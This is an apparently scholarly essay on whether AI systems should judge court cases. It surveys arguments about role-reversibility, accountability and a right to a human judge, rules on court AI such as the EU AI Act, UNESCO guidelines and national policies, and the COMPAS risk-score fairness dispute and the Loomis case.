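In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base the case for human judges on democracy. They argue that citizens govern themselves only if those who pass judgment could one day face judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". A machine can't be prosecuted or lose custody of a daughter, so it can't judge on these terms, however good its decisions are.

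In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call this a deontic reason, meaning one based on duty rather than results. It would apply even if machines became demonstrably superior "in every utilitarian sense". They add that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A review on the legal website Jotwell supports their first article and points out that authoritarian legal systems are among the keenest on automatic judgments of guilt or "trustworthiness".

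Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the best reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they know they will never bear. A machine has nothing to gain from favouring other machines, and the legislators who wrote the rules would still have to live under them.

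Role reversal is also rather limited in existing courts. According to official figures McCallum cites on Inforrm, 69 per cent of court judges in England and Wales are 50 or over and 70 per cent are former barristers. Such a judge could in theory end up claiming disability benefits, but few are likely to worry about it. The argument is more convincing for juries, which are drawn from the public, and perhaps for family courts, since judges have children and get divorced too.

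Mercy is harder to assess. A machine could shorten the same sentences as a merciful judge, and by the same amount. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably say that this isn't mercy, but someone who cares mainly about the prisoners may question how much that distinction matters.

### Reasons and correlations

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) also rejects AI judges, but for a different reason. He assumes for the sake of argument that the machine meets any standard Volokh could set. In one imaginary world, a Martian physicist knows the position of every particle and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. In another, a "syntax monster" does the same from statistical patterns in existing texts. People in both worlds put these creatures in charge of their courts.

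Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain patterns of letters occur in certain texts, which implies that a human judge would have written this order. This explains how the order came about but not what justifies it, which is what Tom asked. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away without paying.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a judge should base a decision at least partly on something normative, meaning something that bears on what ought to happen, such as a rule or a precedent. The second is that current AI systems, and any developed from them, base their output on correlations and nothing normative. It follows that their rulings lack a basis that a ruling ought to have, even if every word matches what a good judge would have written. The requirement is very easy for a human judge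 to meet. Even one who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because the existence of a rule is at least the right kind of reason for a decision.

Volokh anticipates this type of objection and answers it with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If Robby's opinions persuade the experts more often than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby, because he cares only whether the opinions are consistent with the rules. He requires the machine to give reasons that support its decision, but not to explain how it reached that decision.

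Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it isn't enough that a decision can be justified after the fact, because onlookers can often find a justification whatever produced the decision. Hard cases may also have no predetermined right answer. The outcome is then right partly because it came from a process people can defend in advance, and he thinks they can defend deciding on reasons more easily than deciding on correlations. A human could review each ruling from scratch, but that would make the machine redundant.

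One response is that human judges may not know why they decide as they do. Cox argues that judges don't provide the kind of explanation people demand of machines, so that demand is no reason to prefer them. McCallum goes further, claiming in a speech that judges mostly construct their judgments after reaching a decision. She hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI systems process information internally, will eventually make a machine's stated reasons match its processing more closely than a judge's reasons match her thinking. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges had no reasons, this would discredit courts altogether without strengthening the case for machines. He is less sure about juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts. He tentatively suggests that only questions of law need a normative basis, and admits that this might allow AI jurors.

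His weaker premise is that all AI systems do is predict what humans would regard as right. That fairly describes how developers train many of them, but less obviously describes what a system does with a case. Suppose a court tells a language model that it must order an interview with any child aged twelve or over, and the model orders one for a thirteen-year-old. If the court raises the age to fourteen, the model stops ordering it. The rule then makes the same difference to the outcome as it would if a clerk applied it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could insist that the model is still only predicting, but because he accepts the judge who applies rules mechanically, he needs to say what she has that the model lacks. He answers that she reasons consciously, at a level that nobody can reduce to the workings of her brain. But he also says that his argument doesn't depend on machines being unconscious.

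Fixed-rule software is also a problem for his argument. A program that rejects appeals filed after one month applies a rule that somebody wrote, so it seems to meet the low standard. Yet he says his argument would forbid automated payment orders.

His argument is strongest against statistical scores. If a system recommends moving the daughter because children from families with similar incomes and addresses did better after a move, her father can object that this is not a reason about him in particular. The objection stands even if the prediction is accurate.

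### Someone to answer for the decision

Some people defend human judges because they want somebody to be accountable for each decision. They argue that whoever uses the state's power over another person should have to explain the decision, face criticism for it and bear some consequence if it was wrong. A machine can generate an explanation, but it has no career or reputation to lose, so they conclude that a person must decide.

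Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility as means to fair and sound results, and sees no need for them if a machine delivers better results without them. The argument also shows only that somebody must answer for a ruling, and that could be a chief judge or a minister who put the machine into service. Human judges don't answer for much in individual cases anyway. In many countries nobody can sue a judge over a bad ruling, and rules protecting judicial independence make dismissal rare. The losing party's real remedy is an appeal, and a legislature could allow appeals from a machine's rulings too.

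An official who answers for 100,000 automated rulings may be able to defend the error rate yet be unable to tell one father why he lost custody of his daughter. If the ruling was wrong, the court may blame the software company, which may blame the data the court supplied. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give a named person the authority and time to reopen any ruling, but a weaker reason to have a human make every decision. If the machine were flawless, few rulings would need reopening, though someone would still have to answer for the decision to use it.

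### Consistency and the growth of the law

Courts should treat like cases alike, and in this respect algorithms are fairer than human judges. Judges differ from one another, and the same judge may differ from one day to the next, whereas an algorithm gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variation in human judgments "noise" in a 2021 book with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. He hopes algorithms will bring "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", the subtitle of his 2022 article.

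McCallum makes the same case with a famous study in which parole boards were more generous after lunch, although she acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers dispute it. Dothan and Maučec say that legal training counters some of judges' biases but not all. Volokh lists likely prejudices of judges, including favoring tall or good-looking people and lawyers who gave money to the judge's election campaign.

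A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. A program prejudiced against fathers harms them in every courtroom that uses it, while a judge with the same prejudice harms only the fathers in her own. Sunstein's point also applies better to scoring formulas than to language models, which can give different answers to the same question or change their answer when someone rewords the facts.

Consistency can also hold back the law's development, which depends partly on judges occasionally refusing to follow the usual pattern. Some judges told Satterthwaite they worried that systems trained on past decisions would stop the law from changing. In its simple form, this worry depends on what machines can do, and it is getting weaker, because a model that can draft a persuasive opinion can also draft one that argues for overruling a precedent. Volokh thinks sufficiently persuasive AI judges could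 handle even most of the questions of legal development that reach the US Supreme Court.

Some of the worry remains, because disagreement among judges can help appeal courts. If a hundred family judges disagree about when a parent may move abroad with a child, the appeal court can see that the rule is unclear and can draw on the competing arguments in their judgments. It gets neither benefit from one model that gives the same answer a hundred times. A court system could use several different models to restore some disagreement, but that would also bring back the noise it had tried to remove.

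People's idea of good judging may also change. Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from a more standardised "codified justice". They argue that AI judging will both encourage and benefit from a shift towards codified justice. If they are right, a legal system that had stopped developing might attract few complaints, because people would have come to expect less discretion. This could happen with an excellent machine, perhaps more easily than with a bad one.

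### A right to a human, or a right to a good machine

Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, asks critics of automation to compare machine failures with human ones. People complain that algorithms are black boxes, but he argues that human decision-making is a black box too, and that implicit bias, custom, laziness and error all influence it. He therefore thinks lawyers should try to minimise danger from both people and machines. He also warns against picking the worst examples. Errors in Ontario's benefits software in 2015 are often cited, but he had difficulty finding evidence of the same problem in later audits and wondered whether the government had fixed it.

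This advice is sound for anything that can be counted. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 claims and software wrongly refuses 50. The software makes half as many errors, but if all 50 affect people with foreign documents, it may have left that group much worse off. The comparison also leaves out the wrong that the dignity argument describes, because error statistics do not record whether anyone heard a parent's case.

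Aziz Huq, an American law professor, examines the proposed right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that it has any general justification and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would give people something specific to challenge. If a system predicts that seven in ten children like this one will do well with their father, and only five in ten do, the mother has grounds for a challenge. If the system is well calibrated, she has no such complaint, though her daughter may still be one of the three who do not do well. Huq's proposal is a good answer to arguments about accuracy, but it doesn't give the mother a human being who listens, and he would need to persuade her that she has no claim to one.

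Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a right to a human decision-maker is well on its way to becoming a universal human right. Satterthwaite finds a right to a human judge within existing fair trial guarantees, but Shany considers the right hard to connect to any existing human right and so treats it as new. In support, he cites laws from several continents, including a 2021 Chinese statute that lets people reject certain fully automated decisions and an African Union convention that came into force in June 2023. He concedes that the content of the right is unsettled, since some laws ban certain automated decisions while others let people opt out or appeal.

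Shany also collects the moral reasons that law-makers give. They worry about arbitrary decisions, discrimination, a lack of accountability and democratic legitimacy, and people's inability to take part. They also consider it an affront to dignity when an algorithm without empathy replaces human beings with their "data shadows". The spread of such laws is good evidence that they have political support, but not that the reasons for them are sound. Several of these reasons would equally support Huq's right to a good machine. The reasons that specifically support having a human decision-maker are mainly the appeals to dignity and democracy.

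The form of the right matters a great deal to the parents in the custody case. If the right lets them opt out of a machine ruling, they can still choose to have one today. An outright ban would remove that choice, and Shany's view that human rights are inalienable might make it hard for them to waive the protection.

### Two years for a human ruling

A right to a human judge does little for someone who can't get one in time. In a speech published on Inforrm, McCallum says the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some people were waiting three to five years for trial. A 2026 commentary in the Daily Journal, an American legal newspaper, mentions a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months. According to Neilson's *'Work with the grain'* (2026), Vos has also cited access to justice in encouraging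 Australian lawyers and judges to embrace AI. Sumption, however, expects AI to help less than ministers hope.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the choice between backlogs and AI judges a false dichotomy. He argues that courts are slow because governments choose to underfund them, and that governments could hire more judges instead. He is right that governments have this option, and a cheap machine court might even reduce the pressure on them to hire. But the parents in the custody case can't set the court's budget, so they still have to choose between a slow ruling from a human judge and a faster one from an AI.

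Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect of the delay. The daughter is four, so 14 years of her childhood remain. The example assumes that one home is better for her, that the temporary arrangement has an even chance of placing her there, that the human judge is right nine times in ten, and that nobody revisits the ruling. If her parents wait two years for the judge, she can expect to spend one of those years in the better home and 10.8 of the next twelve, or 11.8 years in all. With a machine that ruled immediately and never erred, she would spend all 14 there. A machine that was right only 84 per cent of the time would do about as well as the human judge, because it would rule two years sooner.

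A parent who accepts the dignity argument could still decide to wait for a human judge, but she should consider that the delay harms her daughter most, even though the right to be heard is her own. This makes the argument less persuasive in custody cases than in a criminal trial, where the defendant is both the one with the right and the one who waits.

The parents' interests also differ. The parent who has the child now gains from delay, because a judge deciding in two years may hesitate to move a settled six-year-old. If a machine ruling requires both parents' consent, that parent can refuse.

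The court could instead use an automated decision now and have a human judge hear the case afresh in two years. For a money claim, this may offer the advantages of both, since the court can order repayment. In the custody case, the girl would by then have spent a third of her life in the home where the automated decision placed her. The judge could still legally move her, but in most cases would have good reason to leave her there.

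## Principles and rules proposed for courts

The bodies that write rules for AI in courts mostly assume that a person will decide, allow software to help, and try to define where that help must stop. Few ask whether a machine could ever judge well enough. In *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication*, Helfer and Fikfak (2025) define this limit in the most detail for bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights and the UN committees that hear individual complaints, accepting software that makes recommendations but not software that decides.

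### A scheme for human rights bodies

In their summary on Verfassungsblog, the two scholars explain why human rights bodies need their own rules. People turn to these bodies as a last resort, after national courts have failed to put a violation right. With rare exceptions, nobody can review their decisions. A ruling against one state also influences courts and governments elsewhere. Human rights bodies read their treaties as living instruments whose protection can grow, and software that learns from past outcomes is poorly suited to this.

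The first two reasons also apply to a national supreme court that turns down an appeal for good. They support both care and speed, because a careless rejection harms someone who has already spent six years in national courts, and so does another long wait. Fikfak (2021) counted more than 65,000 open applications at the Strasbourg court when its president, Robert Spano, announced that it was looking into automating parts of registration.

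Helfer and Fikfak judge a tool by whether it preserves what they consider essential to human judging, including discretion, dignity and individualised justice. Of the six functions they consider, they strongly endorse digitisation, grouping similar cases, and fixed calculations when staff first register an application. Decision-tree guidance, summaries and translations must meet their general condition that staff and judges stay free to accept, change or reject the result. They reject the sixth function, prediction, when it concerns whether a state violated the treaty. This appears stricter than requiring a human to make the final decision, because they object to the prediction even if a judge could ignore it.

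### One complaint to Strasbourg

A hypothetical prisoner in Romania writes to the Strasbourg court by hand. He has 2.8 square metres of floor space in a shared cell, and guards once beat him. Under the court's case law, less than three square metres in a shared cell creates a strong presumption of degrading treatment, so the cell alone gives him a good case.

Scanning software turns his form into text. If it misses the decimal point, it records the cell as 28 square metres instead of 2.8, and the presumption no longer applies. Every later tool works from the digitised text, although digitisation is the function that worries people least.

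A program then checks whether he applied within four months of the final decision in Romania. Helfer and Fikfak allow this kind of calculation, but if the program rejected him on its own, nobody would review the decision. The court could avoid this with little extra work by having a lawyer look only at the applications that fail the check. If 80 applications in 1,000 failed, the lawyer would read those 80 files, and the other 920 would reach a person later anyway.

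Next, the software groups the prisoner's complaint with 300 others about overcrowding in the same prisons, so that the court can settle the common issue once. He also reports a beating, on page six of his form. If nobody notices it, he may win compensation for overcrowding but never get a ruling on the beating. The registry lawyer therefore needs the power to remove a case from its group, and enough time to read the file and find any reason to do so.

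Under the scheme, no tool would estimate whether Romania had violated his rights. Fikfak's figures show one reason. In the court's database, 94 per cent of cases against Romania under article 3, the ban on torture and degrading treatment, ended in a violation. A tool that gave every such case a score of 0.94 would be well calibrated for cases like those in the database, but the score would not reflect the conditions in this man's cell. The tool would also greatly overrate most new complaints, because the court turns away most applications long before it decides whether there was a violation.

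The line between grouping complaints and predicting their results is harder to draw than it looks, though. If every complaint in the overcrowding group has ended in a violation, placing a prisoner's complaint in that group comes close to predicting the result. Helfer and Fikfak could reply that a lawyer can check the facts behind the grouping, such as the prison, the dates and the size of the cell. That reply is fair when the tool groups by listed facts, but weaker when a language model groups files by overall resemblance.

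### Oversight before and after

Accountability has two parts in this scheme. The first is institutional oversight, which begins with deciding, before a tribunal buys or builds a tool, whether it is compatible with individualised justice. A tool that contributes to decisions on admissibility or merits also needs a public review, and possibly an external oversight body. The tribunal should consult states, lawyers, litigants and civil society groups, then keep measuring the tool's accuracy and consistency and recalibrate it when necessary.

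Consulting states is awkward because they are the defendants, and a government that often loses in Strasbourg would benefit from a tool that rejected more applications. Accuracy is also difficult to measure in a court whose decisions are final. The obvious test is agreement with the court's past decisions, but a tool could score well by repeating old mistakes. The external body would therefore need people who can reassess a sample of cases from scratch.

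The second part is explanation, which the court would give to the public in advance and to the parties afterwards. The prisoner would learn what kind of tool the court had used and what the judges had done with its recommendation, but only if the tool had helped with a substantive decision. He might never find out if software had put his complaint at the back of the queue for three years.

None of these proposals binds any court. *AI and Courts* (Fikfak and Helfer, 2026) presents the accountability framework as a way to mitigate harm from these tools, which is a more modest aim than preventing it.

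### Charters, guidelines and a treaty

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted the oldest of the main instruments, an ethical charter, in December 2018. The charter was written with case-law search engines, prediction software and criminal risk scores in mind, before the language models that judges now use existed. Under its principle of user control, judges should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and should not have to follow that result. The charter also asks for outside audits and for teams that combine legal and technical knowledge. It is not binding, but later texts return to the same ideas. In 2025 the Council of Europe followed it with guidelines on generative AI in courts, which stress traceability and effective human oversight and address the state's liability for damage the technology causes.

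Satterthwaite calls the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and reports that 16 countries had signed it by July 2025, including several outside Europe. Countries must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by it, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

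Article 4 of the treaty requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations. Article 5 requires them to seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. The treaty doesn't list permitted court software or grant a right to a human judge. Its main enforcement mechanism is a conference of the member states, to which each must report. Litigants can't sue there, so they would have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

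UNESCO published its guidelines on AI use in courts and tribunals in December 2025. According to the Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025), they contain fifteen principles, including transparency, accountability and human oversight, along with practical advice for judges and court administrators. The UN Innovation Network's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* describes the aim as strengthening "human-led justice". UNESCO cannot enforce the guidelines, so they matter mostly as a model for judiciaries that have no rules on AI, which appear to be common judging by UNESCO's survey.

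Satterthwaite recommends that judiciaries draw on the UNESCO guidelines when they write their own. Her recommendations don't bind states either, but some are more specific than anything in the treaty. She says that judges, rather than ministries, should decide whether a court uses AI and which tools it uses. Courts should keep non-digital options available. Rules of evidence should make no exception for privately owned tools, and courts should admit AI-produced evidence only if it meets the standard applied to traditional forensic methods. Predictive analytics should never be a basis for prosecution or detention. This rule would exclude many uses of risk scores in criminal courts.

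Giving judges the choice protects them from a government that might use software to steer their rulings. But judges may know little about the technology they are buying, and they have an interest in anything that reduces their workload. Satterthwaite tries to address both concerns with training, advice from technologists, small pilots, and publication of key information about each system so that outsiders can challenge it.

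### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, is the only one of the main instruments that regulates court software in detail and with penalties. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to those it classifies as high-risk. These include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Similar tools for arbitration and mediation are also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Software that a benefits agency uses to assess whether someone qualifies for payments falls under a separate entry.

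Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before first use, keep the logs for at least six months and inform the people whose cases the system helps to decide. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions.

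These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The main official reason is that the technical standards, which tell suppliers how to comply, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

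The delay may last longer for some courts. If a supplier lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Under the 2024 text of the Act, systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if their design stayed the same. A court that buys a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before it has to meet the requirements. But if a new language model counts as a significant design change, many tools may lose this protection early, because suppliers replace their models often.

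The 2026 regulation also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, which was already in force. Courts and suppliers must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The EU AI Act's clearest statement on human judges is in Recital 61 of its preamble, which allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret EU laws but does not treat them as binding. The Act's binding articles require human oversight of high-risk systems but do not prohibit a machine judge outright. It is also unclear whether the rules for systems that "assist a judicial authority" would cover a system that replaced the judge. A court would probably read the Act to cover such a system, to avoid the absurd result that full automation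 escaped the rules for partial automation.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. For court systems, these must be data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. A supplier that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The authorities may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so they can examine the product but can hardly question a judge about how carefully she read its draft.

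The table compares the five instruments on the four demands that recur in this debate.

| Instrument | Legal status | Transparency | Expertise | Efficiency | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe charter, 2018 | Not binding | Understandable methods, outside audits | Teams of lawyers and technical specialists | Encourages tools that improve it | Judges can review results and depart from them |
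| Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Requirements suited to context and risk | Encourages digital literacy | No specific duty | Protects judicial independence and access to justice |
| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Not binding | Among the fifteen principles | Practical advice for judges and administrators | Expects better case management | Human oversight of AI |
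| Satterthwaite's UN report, 2025 | Not binding | Publish key information on each system | Train judges, consult technologists | Compare AI with simpler solutions first | A human judge, and judges choose the tools |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Inform people affected, keep logs | Competent and trained overseers | Lighter rules for minor and preparatory tasks | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output |

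Efficiency gets the least attention, although it is why most courts want the software. A court that follows all five instruments may still not know how much risk a given delay would justify. The AI Act sets no maximum error rate for court software and no minimum time for checking a draft.

### Where help becomes a decision

The European Commission has tried to show which tools count as high-risk in practice. It published *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies about fifteen kinds of court software. These examples are guidance, and a court could disagree with them.

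A system that analyses the file and drafts the reasoning or the ruling is high-risk. A system that drafts orders for payment when nobody disputes the debt is also high-risk, even though such cases are simple, because its output is so close to the decision. A tool that searches a database by keyword or area of law is not high-risk unless it also reads the facts of the case, selects the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply.

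The Act also exempts systems in the high-risk category that only perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work for an assessment, or improve work that a person has already completed. But suppliers can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless parts. The Service Desk gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts facts, finds similar decisions and proposes text for the ruling. Fact extraction alone might qualify for an exemption, but the whole system is high-risk because its combined output may influence the result. The Act allows a court to use such a tool, subject to the duties for high-risk systems, but Helfer and Fikfak would probably object to its use in Strasbourg if it based its proposals on how similar cases ended.

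A tool's classification under the Act also depends on when it is used. A tool that reads the file and proposes an answer before the judge has one is high-risk. One that compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points she seems to have missed can be exempt, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. This favors having the judge decide first, though the Act doesn't require it.

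Some of the exclusions are doubtful. The Service Desk treats software that assigns cases to judges as ancillary administration if it considers only factors such as specialisation, workload and holidays. Yet the Polish dispute over random assignment was about whether someone could manipulate who hears a case, which may affect the outcome more than a draft does. Transcription is also outside the category, although the Service Desk acknowledges that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. Software that improves the style of a judgment would be exempt if it leaves the content alone. But Satterthwaite warns that a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may alter its legal meaning. This may happen even if the supplier did not intend the tool to change the content.

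The treatment of admissibility is more convincing. A program that labels a new claim as a contract or inheritance case can be exempt, but one that recommends whether the court should admit the case cannot, unless it only makes technical checks. Later review by staff doesn't change this because, as the Commission has recognised, a recommendation to turn someone away is close to a decision, regardless of who formally issues it.

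A larger difficulty is that the classification depends on what the supplier intends the system for. The makers of general chatbots do not usually intend them for judging, so a judge who pastes a case file into one and asks who should win is using a product outside the high-risk category for a purpose the category covers. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the supplier's duties. An individual judge is unlikely to write the technical documentation for a chatbot, so a court that wants to comply would do better to ban such use or provide an approved tool.

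### National rules that draw other lines

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, is binding and has been in force since October 2025. It leaves the choice of tools fairly open, but under article 15 only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising the courts and simplifying judicial work, and authorises AI in the ordinary courts until the EU AI Act fully applies. This gives the ministry a role that Satterthwaite would give to judges.

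Quebec's 2026 judicial guidelines restrict the tasks instead, barring AI from legal reasoning and from drafting reasons. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in São Paulo, decides first and then lets a language model draft the reasons. Italian law would seem to allow this because he makes every decision it reserves for judges, but under the Quebec guidelines he would have to write the reasons himself.

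There is a good argument for the stricter rule. Judges sometimes discover while writing that they can't honestly justify their first view. A model that writes fluent reasons for any result removes that test. But drafting takes time, and the burden would be heaviest in courts like Brazil's, where the caseload is largest. The ban might also lead judges to use models secretly, since a reader can't reliably tell from a judgment who drafted it.

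In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. It prohibits using AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments under any circumstances. It also requires courts to record each use of an AI tool, including how a person verified the output. Staff and judges who break the policy may face disciplinary action. The policy has a narrower reach than Italy's law but is easier to enforce, because the High Court supervises the people it binds.

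Brazil's National Council of Justice took a more permissive approach in its Resolution 615, also from 2025. Judges may use generative AI to help with drafting if they review the result and remain responsible for it. They can choose whether to mention this in the ruling, but the court's internal system must record it automatically for monitoring and audit. The council can use these records to count uses, but if the ruling doesn't mention AI, the losing side has no reason to suspect it was used. Making disclosure optional helps to explain why so few Brazilian judges tell the parties that they used AI.

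### Verifying that a human is in control

All of these texts rely in some way on a person remaining in charge, which is much easier to require than to verify. Satterthwaite considers it extremely difficult in practice to distinguish tools that only assist a judge from tools that interfere in the decision, and thinks keeping a human in the loop will often not be enough. Fikfak made a similar point about the Strasbourg registry in 2021. A lawyer who receives a recommendation will probably assume it is right, and the algorithm then becomes "a proxy or subordinate decision-maker". An outside observer cannot tell whether a lawyer who agrees with the recommendation thought carefully about it or delegated her judgment.

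The AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, requiring suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the bias and can disregard or reverse the output. A warning on the screen and a "reject" button might largely meet this requirement. But training and cautionary instructions have had limited success, so a supplier could comply in full while judges continued to approve the output uncritically.

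If a judge approves 194 of 200 automated drafts without changes, the acceptance rate alone can't show whether the drafts were excellent or she had stopped reading them. To find out, the court could mix in 20 drafts from closed cases with errors planted in them. Catching 18 would suggest that she reviews drafts carefully before approving them, while catching only five would reveal a problem that her signatures had not. The test adds about a tenth to her reading and puts no real litigant at risk.

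Many judges would resist a record of how often each of them disagrees with the software, and with serious reason. Such a record is evidence of oversight, but a government could also use it to find the judges who disagree too much. Satterthwaite describes AI tools in Chinese courts that monitor and evaluate judges' decisions and give them an incentive to conform to the model's output. She also cites a warning by the UN Secretary-General that judges may face reprisals for departing from a recommendation. The judiciary would therefore have to hold the records itself and publish only totals for each court. Outsiders would then have to trust the judges' account of their own diligence, much as they do now.

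Lawmakers can write rules that are easier to check when they want to. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, the AI Act forbids action on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. It has no such rule for draft judgments. Having two judges review every draft would cost more than most courts could expect to save, but a court could require one judge to record a provisional outcome, with a sentence or two of reasons, before seeing the software's. Timestamps would show which entry came first, but not whether the judge had read the file, and a judge in a hurry could enter a guess. Even then, the judge would have to notice any disagreement between that guess and the draft.

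## Risk scores in criminal courts and conflicting measures of fairness

Before deciding on bail or a sentence, many American judges see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In Satterthwaite's view, such a prediction should never be the basis for detention. The scores are decision support because a judge can disregard them. Researchers have compared thousands of these predictions with what the defendants later did, and the results have led to a long dispute about what makes a score fair.

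### From past records to a score

A risk score is a statistical prediction based on the records of past defendants. Facts such as youth or earlier arrests, which were associated with reoffending within, say, two years, each carry a weight, and a new defendant's score is the sum of the weights that apply to her. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial. The PSA's developers appear to have estimated the weights for its nine factors with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Most tools in use rely on older statistical methods like this one rather than on machine learning.

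Someone must also decide which scores count as high. COMPAS, a commercial tool, gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A lower cut-off flags more people who would not have reoffended, while a higher one misses more people who go on to reoffend. Statistics can show how many errors of each kind a cut-off produces, but choosing one also requires a value judgment about how many people it is worth jailing needlessly to prevent one crime.

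The scores rank people only moderately well. Researchers usually measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. This value is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. At the top of that range, a tool ranks more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

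### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica said COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept only the scores that staff had assigned before trial. They then searched court and jail records for new offences within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed hearings. They treated both medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend.

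Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black people had a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white people. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white people had a low score, against 28 per cent of Black people.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer equivant, formerly Northpointe, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that a high score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race, and ProPublica's figures support this. Of those with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the tool and called ProPublica's statistics faulty. They tested calibration by comparing the reoffending rates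 of Black and white defendants at each score, and found that COMPAS passed.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was considering COMPAS at the same time. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

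Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not find out how it had weighted the facts about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that the scores were wrong. This answered only part of his complaint. If the report listed the wrong number of earlier arrests, he could correct it, but he could not learn how much his arrests had raised his score or whether the formula counted them sensibly.

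He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. The court accepted the practice, reasoning that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that left out gender would misjudge both.

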